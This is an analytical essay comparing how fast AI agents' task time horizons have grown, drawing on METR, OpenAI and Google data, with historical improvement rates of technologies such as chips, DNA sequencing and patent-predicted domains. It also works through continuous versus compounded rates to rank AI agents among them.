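The study's format may also have affected the result. Each task included all the information it required, and models had to answer in at most 700 words. They couldn't open files, use software or ask anyone a question. An agent doing a week of real work has to do all of these things, and its errors can accumulate. The word limit should have made long tasks look harder if they needed longer answers, as Mertens and colleagues point out, but 84% of the answers were under 600 words.

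The length of task that leading models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. This doubling time is shorter than any of METR's for software. On 1.5-hour tasks, however, the success rate rose only from 60% to just over 70% in those 15 months.

Both can be true because the curve is flat. A drop of 0.27 per tenfold increase in length is a drop of 0.081 per doubling, so s is 0.081. Dividing this by the doubling time of 2.7 months gives a g of 0.030 a month. On METR's tasks, s is 0.6 and the doubling time is 131 days, or 4.3 months, so g is 0.14 a month. The log-odds of success therefore rose almost five times as fast on METR's tasks, even though the doubling time was longer there.

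At 2.7 months per doubling, the horizon grows 47-fold in fifteen months. The horizon at a 60% success rate would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 70 hours, while the horizon at 80% never exceeded about five minutes. If the curve had been as steep as the one Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data, the same gains in success would have implied a doubling time of nearly 11 months. METR itself fitted a curve to each agent separately, and with the average slope of those curves, 0.6 per doubling of task length, the doubling time would have been 20 months.

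Mertens and colleagues similarly warn that if the curve were almost flat, a tiny and practically worthless improvement would produce a very short doubling time. They prefer to measure progress by success rates. By that measure, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length.

The study's value for s is a third of METR's minimum of 0.25, so METR's rule would exclude these data from a comparison of horizons. The study is good evidence that progress extends well beyond programming, but its 2.7-month doubling time shouldn't be used to rank AI agents against other technologies. Using it would rank AI agents higher because long tasks were barely harder than short ones, even though success rates were improving more slowly than on METR's tasks.

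### Work that is hard to verify

Developers have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically and models can learn from the results. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues looked at whether other tasks show the same rate. Besides the much longer and more expensive tasks behind the 3.6-month doubling time, they included work that depends on judgement. For example, Newsroom America reports that models graded philosophical arguments and designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored.

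Models graded the arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. However, METR rated the design work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with that rating unless the reports refer to different bars or tasks.

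These results show that AI agents still perform worse at this work than at programming, but not how fast the gap is changing. The grades have no unit, so moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be a large or small improvement. To calculate a doubling time, METR would need hard-to-verify tasks of many lengths and people to score every attempt. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

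### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that use their own agents have records of real assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) includes success rates on work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without intervention 23% of the time in March and 46% in October.

With a success rate of 46% on these tasks, the 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours. METR's November update put the 50% horizon of leading models on METR's tasks at about a working week, which is 13 to 20 times longer.

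The odds of success inside OpenAI rose from 0.30 to 0.85 over seven months, a gain of 1.05 in log-odds, or 0.15 a month. On METR's tasks, g is 0.14 a month if the horizon doubles every 131 days and 0.17 if it doubles every 3.6 months. If success falls as steeply with task length inside OpenAI as it does on METR's tasks, OpenAI's horizon doubled every four months. If it falls less steeply, the doubling time was shorter.

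OpenAI cautions that its staff changed what they delegated over this period. The success rate understates progress if researchers handed over harder assignments as agents improved, but overstates it if they learned which assignments to keep for themselves or wrote clearer instructions. OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), described agents as handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. That favours the first possibility, though researchers could also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

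According to the same September post, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks in October, because an agent can reliably complete some long tasks and always fail at others of the same length, as GPT-5's results near its horizon showed.

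Success also varies with the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Assigning agents more of one type of task and less of the other would therefore change their overall success rate a great deal, even if the agents stayed the same.

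Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws much more pessimistic conclusions from the same OpenAI data and similar data Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam argues that horizons in real work are far shorter than popular charts imply and that the gap is widening.

For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR horizon. The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. At 80% success, the converted horizons of the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress from 2025, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal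 horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam lists three objections from critics: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the assignments may be impossible.

The first objection has some merit, because a direct measurement would be better than a converted estimate. But a rough check supports the ratio of 33. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, that ratio gives a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours for the same model. METR's own results suggest a similar number. They put the 50% horizon at about 40 hours and the 80% horizon four to six times shorter, at 7 to 10 hours. So the finding that the benchmark horizon is about 30 to 50 times longer than the internal one at 80% success doesn't depend on the ECI.

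Anthropic's lead, if it has one, could help explain why the ratio rises from 33 to 133 when Naam switches from the same model to the best available one. It can't explain the 33, because both sides of that ratio are for the same model. Naam has little data on Anthropic's internal work and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI.

Impossible tasks could shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of real assignments were impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On a curve as steep as METR's, that would cut the 80% horizon to about a fifth of what it would be without the impossible tasks, and the 50% horizon to two thirds. If 20% of assignments were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

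OpenAI's numbers fit this pattern. Its 50% horizon of two to three hours is 10 to 15 times its 80% horizon of 12 minutes, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. Impossible assignments would produce this larger gap, but so would a mix of very easy and very hard ones.

All three objections are mainly about the size of the gap. Only Naam's second claim, that horizons on real work are growing more slowly, would affect the ranking.

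The evidence so far is thin. Naam compares OpenAI's 80% horizon in June and October with what the forecasts predicted. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2.2 in that time, so the dispute is about whether a horizon of roughly ten minutes doubled in four months. A modest change in the tasks researchers delegated could hide a doubling or make one appear where there was none. From March to October, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose about as fast as METR's trend implies. The 80% horizon could still have grown more slowly than forecast if agents improved more on long assignments than on short ones, where impossible or badly specified tasks may account for most of the remaining failures.

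A rough calculation suggests that the horizon on real work has doubled at least once every ten months since 2023. GPT-4's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was about 40 seconds. If GPT-4 would have done equally well on OpenAI's internal assignments, the horizon on those assignments grew from 40 seconds in March 2023 to 12 minutes in autumn 2026, which is just over four doublings in three and a half years. If GPT-4 was worse at real assignments than at METR's tasks, as later models are, the horizon started lower and has doubled faster than once every ten months.

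Doubling every ten months is slower than METR's long-run rate of about six and a half months, but still more than twice as fast as the two-year version of Moore's law. Even Tesla's software, at 20 months, is slightly faster than Moore's law. The gap Naam describes is therefore a good reason to distrust predictions of when agents will take over a given job, but a much weaker reason to think their horizons grow at an ordinary pace.

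## Choosing a collection of technology improvement rates

Ranking AI agents against other technologies requires a list of improvement rates, and Moore's law is only one rate. Since the 1970s researchers have compiled several lists, with between 14 and 1,757 entries. Some track what a technology can do and others what it costs. The longest list consists of predicted rates, because nobody has kept performance records for most technologies. The lists also differ in what they count as one technology and how they calculate a rate, so AI agents could rank differently in each.

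### Performance records

*The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) covers the longest stretch of history. Lienhard collected records for 14 technologies, from mechanical clocks to computers, with the clock records starting in 1400. He measured each technology by a quality that engineers had tried hard to improve, such as the accuracy of clocks, the thermal efficiency of steam engines or the depth of drilled wells. He excluded measures of size for its own sake, such as the height of buildings and the length of ships.

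Lienhard expressed progress as n, the factor by which the quality grows in 30 years, which he took to be an inventor's working life. The continuous rate follows from it:

k = ln(n) / 30.

The accuracy of clocks grew by a factor of 1.95 every 30 years, so k is ln(1.95) / 30, or 2.2% a year. Between 1945 and 1970, computer performance grew at a pace that would multiply it by a trillion in 30 years, so k is 92% a year. The median of the 14 rates is 7% a year.

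Each rate covers only the period when the technology was still improving. Lienhard's steam engine record stops in 1850 because efficiency was nearing physical limits, and his clock record stops in the 1920s, when electrical clocks took over. Including the flat years would lower the averages. The list is therefore a fairly demanding comparison for AI agents, whose horizons haven't levelled off either.

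Lienhard also argued that a technology keeps the rate it starts with, but newer technologies start faster. In his data, technologies that began before 1832 took about 40 years to improve by a factor of e (about 2.7). For those that began later, this time shrank by a factor of e for every 36 years between 1832 and their start. Extending this rule to 2019, the year of GPT-2, gives a doubling time of less than two months, which is less than a third of METR's 196 days. The rule rests on 14 technologies, several of them from the *Guinness Book of World Records*, and it clearly fails as a forecast for AI agents.

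Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, grouped devices by function. For example, they put lead-acid batteries, lithium-ion batteries and flywheels together because they all store energy. When one kind of device replaced another, they continued the same record, whereas Lienhard would have started a new one. They then fitted an exponential to the best values of each period. This is closer than Lienhard's approach to METR's method, which follows the leading models even when developers change how they build them.

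Each of their measures divides a useful output by something engineers have to economise on. For energy storage, the measures are watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. Their 2006 study of information technology and their 2008 study of energy cover 14 measures in total, most of them over more than a century.

| Function | Information technology, yearly progress | Energy technology, yearly progress |
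|---|---|---|
| Storage | 21% to 26% | 3% to 4% |
| Transport | 19% | 4% to 13% |
| Transformation | 31% to 37% | 5% to 6% |

The median improvement rate is 23.5% for the six information measures and about 4.5% for the eight energy measures. Even the fastest energy measure, power transmitted multiplied by the distance it travels, improved more slowly than the slowest information measure. AI agents would therefore have to outpace information technology, not just energy technology, to rank near the top.

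A function's overall improvement rate can hide faster progress in one kind of device. The energy that capacitors store per litre grew by 21.5% a year, compared with 3.7% for batteries. But the best capacitors stored only about a hundredth as much as the best batteries, so they would be a poor choice for powering an electric car.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, used a narrower unit, the technology domain, and studied 28 of them. A domain consists of devices that perform one function using one branch of scientific knowledge, so batteries and capacitors are in separate domains. In the 2014 working paper, Magee and colleagues reported that the logarithm of performance followed a straight line over time in all 28, judged by both the closeness of the fit and its confidence interval. When they related performance to the number of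 patents instead of the date, fewer than half of the domains fit this well.

This result supports ranking technologies by a rate per year. If progress depended mainly on inventive effort, and effort grew much faster in some domains than in others, comparing progress per patent or per dollar of research would make more sense. The date alone describes progress in the measured domains well but doesn't explain it. Measured rates for domains of this kind range from 3% to 65% a year.

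### Cost records

Farmer and Lafond estimated how fast the unit costs of many technologies fell. Most of their data comes from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which Bela Nagy and collaborators originally developed. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues used a nearly identical set of 62 technologies to test which formulas best predict costs. Two formulas roughly tied for best: the generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

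Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, explained why the two laws are hard to tell apart, and tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. If cumulative production grows at a constant continuous rate r, and the logarithm of cost falls by w for each unit rise in the logarithm of cumulative production, then cost falls over time at the rate

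k = w × r.

If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, w is −ln(0.8) / ln(2), or 0.32. Costs then fall by 6.4% a year if cumulative production grows by 20% a year, and by 12.9% if it grows by 40%. Publications on Wright's law often list the 20%, known as the learning rate. It is a percentage per doubling of production, not per year, so it should not be included in a ranking of yearly rates.

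Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Their estimate of the rate is the average yearly change. Everything between the first and last years cancels out, which leaves

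k = (ln(first cost) − ln(last cost)) / number of years.

Unlike METR's regression, this estimate depends only on the first and last years, so an unusual value in either can shift it considerably.

The 53 rates run from 1% a year for carbon black, a pigment and filler for rubber, to 84% for DNA sequencing. The median is 7%, which halves a cost in ten years. Only five technologies improved by more than 12% a year:

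| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Years of data |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 84% | 13 |
| Hard disks | 58% | 20 |
| Transistors | 50% | 38 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 45% | 37 |
| Laser diodes | 36% | 13 |

DNA sequencing has the highest rate, but also the least certain. Its yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.83, and there are only 12 of them, so the standard error of their average is 0.83 / √12, or 0.24. If the changes are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 137% a year. The interval for transistors, which have a longer and steadier record, is only 42% to 58%. Farmer and Lafond found that, across the list, costs that fall faster also fluctuate more from year to year. AI agents could therefore rank above or below DNA sequencing without a statistically significant difference between the two rates.

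Dropping the 13 technologies without significant improvement raised the median only from 6% to 7% and left the top of the list unchanged. The choice of the remaining technologies has a larger effect on rankings. Farmer and Lafond took whatever data they could find, and 39 of the 53 entries are chemicals, plastics or metals. Many of these records come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Without those 39 entries, the median would still be between 7% and 8%, but the five fast technologies would make up 36% of the list instead of 9%. A technology ranked just below them would drop from the top tenth to the middle third.

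Cost records also leave out improvements in quality. A television set from the end of the record does more than one from the beginning, so the change in price understates the progress. Coal and nuclear plants became cleaner and safer, which raised their costs. Farmer and Lafond wanted to adjust for such changes, but that would have taken too much work, and excluding every questionable series would have left them with little data.

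### Predictions from patents

Measured records cover only a small part of technology. An earlier study measured improvement rates in 30 domains, whose patents make up less than 15% of the US patent system, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. To cover the rest, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies*, predicted rates for 1,757 domains, which together include 97% of US patents.

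The method starts by sorting patents into domains. Magee's group once did this by reading thousands of patents, which took a very long time and could give two readers different sets for the same technology, according to an earlier MIT News article. In 2012, Magee and Christopher Benson found a repeatable alternative that uses the classes each patent has in the US and international systems. Patents that share both classes tend to belong to the same technology, so each large enough overlap between a US class and an international class can serve as a domain.

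The next step uses patent citations, which link each patent to the earlier ones it builds on. These links form a network of millions of inventions. A patent is more central in this network when more chains of citations from older inventions to newer ones pass through it. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) compared several patent measures. It found that the most reliable predictor of a domain's improvement rate was the centrality of the patents that the domain's own patents cite, and that domains citing more central patents tend to improve faster.

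Averaging this centrality over a domain's patents gives the domain a score. For the measured domains, the researchers know both the score and the actual rate, so they can fit a formula that converts scores into rates. They then apply the formula to every other domain's score, which gives each an estimated rate without needing any performance data for that domain.

Triulzi and colleagues cross-validated the method by repeatedly setting aside some of the measured domains at random, fitting the formula to the others and comparing its predictions with the actual rates of the domains set aside. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates, modestly more than the 58% (a correlation of 0.76) for an earlier measure. That measure, from Benson and Magee's *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (2015), combined how often and how quickly later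 patents cite a domain's patents.

The regression explains 64% of the variance in improvement rates, so its typical error is still 60% as large as the typical difference between a domain's rate and the average (√0.36 = 0.6). This makes the prediction for any single domain rough. The predictions also vary less than the real rates, with a standard deviation only 80% as large, because a regression pulls uncertain cases towards the average. The list therefore probably contains too few domains with unusually high or low rates within the measured range. If the growth rate of AI agents' task horizons is higher than 95% of the predicted rates, it may be higher than a somewhat smaller share of the real ones.

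The fastest prediction in the 2020 preprint is 228.8% a year, for client-server applications in network management. That is three and a half times the fastest measured rate, 65%, so it couldn't be tested against any measured domain.

An invented example shows how much the choice of formula matters outside the measured range. Suppose domain scores run from 0 for the slowest measured domain, which improves by 3% a year, to 1 for the fastest, which improves by 65%. If each equal increase in score multiplies the rate by the same factor, a domain with a score of 1.39 improves by 216% a year. If each increase adds the same amount instead, that domain improves by 89%. Data from the measured domains can show which formula fits better between 0 and 1, but not whether it still holds at 1.39.

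The fastest domains are also predominantly software, unlike most of the measured ones. Singh told MIT News that people have rarely, if ever, made long-term performance measurements in software. A formula that works for batteries and chips may also work for software, but the cross-validation can't show that it does. Software patents might cite central inventions for reasons that have little to do with how fast software improves.

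In the version of the study published in *Research Policy* in 2021, the rates range from 2% to 216%. The slowest domain is still mechanical skin treatment for hair removal and wrinkles, but the fastest is now dynamic information exchange and support systems. The preprint's fastest domain must have dropped from 228.8% to 216% or less, unless its definition changed. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, gave the preprint's maximum as 288.8%, which appears to be a misprint for 228.8%.

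The bulk of the distribution is less sensitive to these problems. ITIF, citing the preprint, reports that more than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, so the median rate is below that. In the published version, more than 80% improve by less than 25%. The journalist Christopher Mims, reprinted in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), gives the example of robotics, at 18.5%. That rate puts robotics, which has a reputation for rapid change, in the fastest 40% of domains, though far below chips.

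The published list appears to be the newest public one of its size, although it draws on patents from 1976 to 2015. *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's chapter in a 2025 volume, reviews a decade of work on forecasting from cost and performance records and sets out a research agenda. Singh and colleagues founded TechNext, a company that has patented the prediction method and in 2026 was offering rates for individual technologies on request.

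TechNext cites one success outside the original check. Using a model from the year 2000, the method projected that solar power would become cheaper than onshore wind, about two decades before it happened. The paper behind this claim dates from 2018, when most of those two decades had already passed, so this is largely a test on past data. The technologies involved also improve fairly slowly (solar modules improved by about 10% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data), so the result adds some confidence in the rates in the middle of the list but none in those at the top.

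### Which lists use continuous rates

Almost all these studies report improvement as a percentage per year, which could mean a continuous or a compounded rate. A study's equations usually show which one it used.

| List | Rates | Range per year | Kind of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lienhard | 14 | 2% to 92% | continuous |
| Koh and Magee | 14 | 3% to 37% | unclear |
| Farmer and Lafond | 53 | 1% to 84% | continuous |
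| Magee and colleagues | 28 | 3% to 65% | continuous |
| Singh and colleagues, 2020 | 1,757 | 1.9% to 228.8% | probably continuous |
| Singh and colleagues, 2021 | 1,757 | 2% to 216% | probably continuous |

Lienhard's growth equation and Farmer and Lafond's cost equation both have the rate in the exponent, so the rate is continuous. Magee and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of performance, and the slopes of those lines are also continuous rates.

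Koh and Magee report "annual progress" from an exponential fit, which could be a continuous or a compounded rate. Their results don't show which. They estimate that electrical transmission of power was about two orders of magnitude better than mechanical transmission in 1890 and eight orders better in 2005, a gain of six. Their yearly rates of 13.2% for electrical and 0.7% for mechanical transmission imply a gain of 6.2 orders if they are continuous and 5.8 if they are compounded. The ambiguity doesn't matter much at these speeds. Their fastest measure, calculations per second, doubled every 1.9 years if the rate is continuous and every 2.2 years if it is compounded.

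The choice matters far more for the patent predictions. If 216% is a continuous rate, performance doubles in 3.9 months and grows almost ninefold in a year. If it is a compounded rate, performance doubles in 7.2 months and slightly more than triples in a year. METR's doubling time of 196 days, or 6.4 months, lies between the two.

The predicted rates are more likely continuous than compounded, because the researchers calibrated their formula on slopes of logarithmic fits, and its predictions are in the same unit. MIT News also gives two rates for integrated chips, 42% in the text and 36.5% in the caption to a chart of all the predicted rates. A compounded rate of 42% equals a continuous rate of 35%, so the two numbers nearly agree if the chart shows continuous rates and the text gives the familiar compounded figure for Moore's law.

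### Matching the list to the question

Most of the lists include chips, so we can compare their rates to see how much the choice of measure and period matters. Lienhard's figure for the number of components on a circuit between 1959 and 1976 is 71% a year. Farmer and Lafond's figure for the cost of a transistor, from a record more than twice as long, is 50%. The figure for chips in the MIT News chart is 36.5%. All three describe what people loosely call Moore's law, but the fastest is almost twice the slowest. A difference that large between AI agents and another technology could therefore come from the choice of measure alone.

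The overlap is also a reason not to merge the lists. Computers, chips, data storage and solar cells would each appear several times, mostly near the top, so the merged list would overstate how many fast-improving technologies there are to compare with AI agents.

The 28 measured domains are the closest match to the time horizon. Both measure what a technology can do, and the domains' rates, like METR's, come from fitting the logarithm of performance against the date. But with only 28 domains, one more or one fewer ranked above AI agents changes the agents' position by almost four percentage points. Koh and Magee's list is better for checking whether any broad function has improved as fast as AI agents for a century while one kind of device replaced another.

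Farmer and Lafond's list suits questions about price, such as how fast the cost of completing a task of fixed length has fallen. Comparing the time horizon with this list means comparing a gain in capability with a fall in price. The list is still useful because it includes each technology's year-to-year variation, which can be used to calculate how certain a rank is.

Only the patent list can give a rank among nearly all technologies. It counts every domain equally, so hair removal has the same weight as computer memory, and a percentile does not reflect economic importance. The list can support a statement such as "faster than at least 80% of domains", because that threshold lies well within the range of measured rates. An exact position among the fastest few dozen domains would rest on extrapolated predictions, mostly for software whose improvement rates nobody has measured.

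## Converting the rates and finding the rank

The technology lists give improvement rates as percentages a year, while METR gives doubling times in days or months. A seven-month doubling time is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.693 / (7/12) = 1.188, or 119% a year. The equivalent yearly compounded rate is exp(1.188) − 1 = 2.28, or 228%.

| Doubling time | What improved at this rate | Continuous rate | Yearly compounded rate |
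|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Transistors per chip (Moore's law, 1975 version) | 35% | 41% |
| 20 months | Tesla's driver assistance | 42% | 52% |
| 7 months | Time horizon, METR's original estimate | 119% | 228% |
| 196 days (6.4 months) | Time horizon, 2019 to November 2025 | 129% | 264% |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | Time horizon since 2023 | 193% | 591% |
| 3.6 months | Time horizon, recent models, November 2026 estimate | 231% | 908% |
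| 3 months | Horizon on a mock AIME mathematics contest | 277% | 1,500% |

The two kinds of rate differ by six percentage points for Moore's law and by more than 1,200 for a three-month doubling time.

The choice between continuous and compounded rates also affects how uncertain an estimate looks. Kinniment and colleagues give an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months around their 3.6-month doubling time. That interval corresponds to continuous rates of 170% to 396%, so the upper end is 2.3 times the lower. In compounded rates it runs from 446% to about 5,150%, and the upper end is more than eleven times the lower.

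### Rank among measured technologies

AI agents rank first on all four lists of measured rates if their task horizons double every seven months or faster. The highest rate on those lists is Lienhard's 92% a year for computers between 1945 and 1970. Even the slow end of the interval for METR's 196-day estimate, a doubling time of 223 days, gives 114% a year.

With a doubling time of 20 months, or 42% a year, Tesla's driver assistance would rank only fifth on Farmer and Lafond's list of 53 technologies, behind DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors and computer memory. It would still come first on Koh and Magee's list, where the fastest measure took almost two years to double.

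Real assignments give a result between these two. The rough estimate for OpenAI's internal work is that the horizon has doubled at least once every ten months, or at least 83% a year. Even at this cautious estimate, AI agents would rank second on Farmer and Lafond's list, just below DNA sequencing at 84%.

At the long-run rate, the time horizon's lead over DNA sequencing isn't statistically secure. Its rate is 129%, against 84% for DNA sequencing, a gap of 45 percentage points. DNA sequencing's average has a standard error of about 24 points, and METR's interval implies a standard error of about 11 points for the time horizon. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(24² + 11²), or about 26 points. The gap is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, and if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

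This calculation is approximate, because the standard error for DNA sequencing measures how much its cost changes varied from year to year, while METR's interval measures uncertainty from which tasks happened to be chosen. Farmer and Lafond also found a mild positive correlation between successive changes in sequencing cost, which makes the average change less certain. The lead over hard disks, at 58%, is more than five standard errors, so second place or better is secure.

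### Rank among nearly all technologies

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the predicted improvement rates of the 20 fastest and the 50 largest of its 1,757 domains. The 20 fastest range from 228.8% a year for network management to 142.1% for graphical user interfaces.

At 129%, AI agents fall below all 20 domains, so they can rank no higher than 21st. At 119%, they also fall below liquid-crystal displays (128.6%), e-commerce (122.8%) and data safety in distributed computing (121.0%), so they can rank no higher than 24th. The lowest possible rank follows from the finding that 201 domains improve faster than integrated chips (36.5%). AI agents are therefore faster than at least 88% of domains at every doubling time in the table below.

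| Doubling time | Continuous rate | Rank with Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies | Rank with Singh and colleagues' 1,757 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 42% | 5th | 35th to 202nd |
| 10 months | 83% | 2nd | 28th to 202nd |
| 7 months | 119% | 1st | 24th at best, probably about 40th |
| 196 days | 129% | 1st | 21st at best |
| 131 days | 193% | 1st | 7th or 8th |
| 3.6 months | 231% | 1st | level with the fastest |
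| 3 months | 277% | 1st | 1st |

The estimate of 40th place comes from the 50 largest domains. Three of them are among the 20 fastest overall, and another three improve by between 119% and 142% a year. If the ratio is the same across the whole list, about 20 domains lie in that range, so about 40 in total improve faster than 119% a year. Six domains are a small sample, but even 60th place would be in the top 4%.

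Singh and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to their rates, but it can't improve on this estimate because it implies that about eight domains exceed 119%, while their tables already show 23. The curve works better in the middle of the list, where it gives a median rate of about 12% a year. At that rate, performance in a typical domain doubles about every six years, eleven times as long as the 196 days for the time horizon.

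Uncertainty about the doubling time affects the patent rank more than the measured ranks. The patent rank could be anywhere from first to 16th within the interval around the 3.6-month estimate, and from first to 18th within the interval around the 131-day estimate. For the 196-day estimate, it is 18th at the fast end of the interval and 25th at best at the slow end. ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human times would matter less, since they changed doubling times by less than 10%.

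The predictions themselves are too rough for exact ranks near the top. In this study, the formula for a domain's rate is

K = exp(6.217 × X − 4.974) × c,

where X is the average centrality of the domain's patents, measured three years after their grant on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor c corrects for having fitted the formula to logarithms. Before this correction, a domain with an average centrality of 0.5 has a predicted rate of about 15%.

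Because X is in the exponent, small differences in centrality produce large differences in rate. Raising X by 0.01 multiplies the rate by 1.064, which would lift the fastest domain from 228.8% to 243%. The domains in fourth to ninth place have rates between 196.4% and 192.8%, which corresponds to a difference in centrality of only 0.003. Rounding METR's doubling time from 130.8 to 131 days is enough to move AI agents from seventh to eighth.

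Counting every domain equally also makes fast domains look rarer than they are. The 20 fastest make up 1.1% of the domains but contain 3.8% of the patents, mainly because network management and data management are among the largest domains on the list. If each domain is weighted by its number of patents, AI agents at the 196-day rate would be faster than at most 96% of the list.

The 20 fastest domains all involve software, so AI agents stand out less when compared with similar technologies. Singh and colleagues assigned 174 domains to computers and communications, and 106 of these, or 61%, improve faster than chips, compared with only about 6% of the other domains. If the 20 to 40 domains ahead of AI agents are nearly all in computers and communications, AI agents rank between the top eighth and the top quarter of that group.

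### Mixing up the two kinds of rate

The growth rates in the patent list are continuous, as the equation for performance by Singh and colleagues confirms by having the rate in the exponent. Their label for the rates, "percentage change per annum", is one that most readers would take to mean the compounded rate. A domain with a rate of 228.8% grows almost tenfold in a year, not by 228.8%, and doubles every 3.6 months.

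The correct rate to compare with this list is 119% for a seven-month doubling time, which ranks AI agents 24th at best, or 129% for a 196-day doubling time, which ranks them 21st at best. At either rate, the time horizon has grown only a little over half as fast as the predicted rate of the fastest domain. It would be a mistake to compare the list with growth per year, which is 228% for the seven-month doubling time and 264% for the 196-day one. The first figure would put AI agents second, less than one point behind network management, and the second would put them first by a wide margin.

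The opposite mistake, treating 228.8% as a compounded rate and converting it to a continuous one, leads to the same wrong rank. The conversion gives ln(3.288) = 1.19, or 119%, which makes a seven-month doubling time look level with the fastest domain.

AI agents already rank first on the measured lists, so the mistake can't raise their rank, but it can change the rank of slower systems. Using the compounded rate of 52% for Tesla's driver assistance would move it from fifth to third on Farmer and Lafond's list, ahead of computer memory and transistors.

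Converting all the rates to doubling times avoids the problem. On the patent list, the fastest domain doubles every 3.6 months, the 20th fastest every 5.9 months, and integrated chips every 23 months. AI agents' task horizons double every 6.4 months over the long run, which places them just after the 20th domain.

### Comparing fast years with fast years

The 131-day and 3.6-month estimates cover a few years of fast progress, and DNA sequencing had a similar period. Around the start of 2008, large sequencing centres replaced the Sanger method with machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7.1 million in October 2007 to about $10,500 in July 2011.

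Sequencing costs fell 680-fold in 45 months. AI agents' time horizon grew 690-fold in 44 months, from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to about 40 hours by November 2026. The continuous rates are 174% a year for sequencing and 178% for the time horizon, practically a tie given how uncertain the longest horizons are.

Sequencing also matches the latest estimate of time-horizon growth over a shorter period. The cost of sequencing a genome fell a hundredfold in the two years to October 2009, to about $70,000. That is a continuous rate of 231% a year, the same as for a doubling time of 3.6 months. The recent growth of the time horizon is extremely fast, but a physical technology has improved at that pace before.

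Over longer periods, the time horizon has a small lead over genome sequencing. The estimated doubling time of 196 days covers about six and three quarter years, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and is equivalent to growth of 129% a year. Over the same length of time from October 2007, the cost of sequencing a genome fell to about $4,900, a rate of 108% a year. Most of that fall came early. Between July 2011 and July 2014 the cost only halved, a rate of about 25% a year.

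Farmer and Lafond's 84% for DNA sequencing is an average over the burst and the slower years around it. Across their 13 years of data, the natural logarithm of the cost fell by about 10.1. The 45 months after October 2007 account for 6.5 of that, or nearly two thirds. Comparing the time horizon's 231% with this 84% would make AI agents look almost three times as fast as sequencing, even though sequencing also reached 231% in its best two years.

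Picking a technology's fastest years after the fact would raise its measured rate even if its underlying pace never changed. Transistor costs fell by 50% a year on average, and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If the changes are independent, the three-year average has a standard deviation of 24 / √3, or 14 points. The fastest three-year stretch in a 38-year record would typically be roughly 78% a year, about two standard deviations above the average. The same calculation for computer memory gives about 89%.

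Both figures are well below 129%, so AI agents' long-run rate is higher than the rate transistors and computer memory would be expected to reach in their best three years. However, the comparison with long-run averages uses less than seven years of AI data, while the records for other technologies often span decades, so AI agents have had less time to slow down.

The computers in Lienhard's data improved by 92% a year for 25 years, a total factor of about ten billion. The time horizon grew by a factor of almost ten thousand from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and at 129% a year it would need about 18 years in total to match the computers' gain. AI agents have improved faster than any of the measured technologies, but computers kept up a high rate for almost four times as long.

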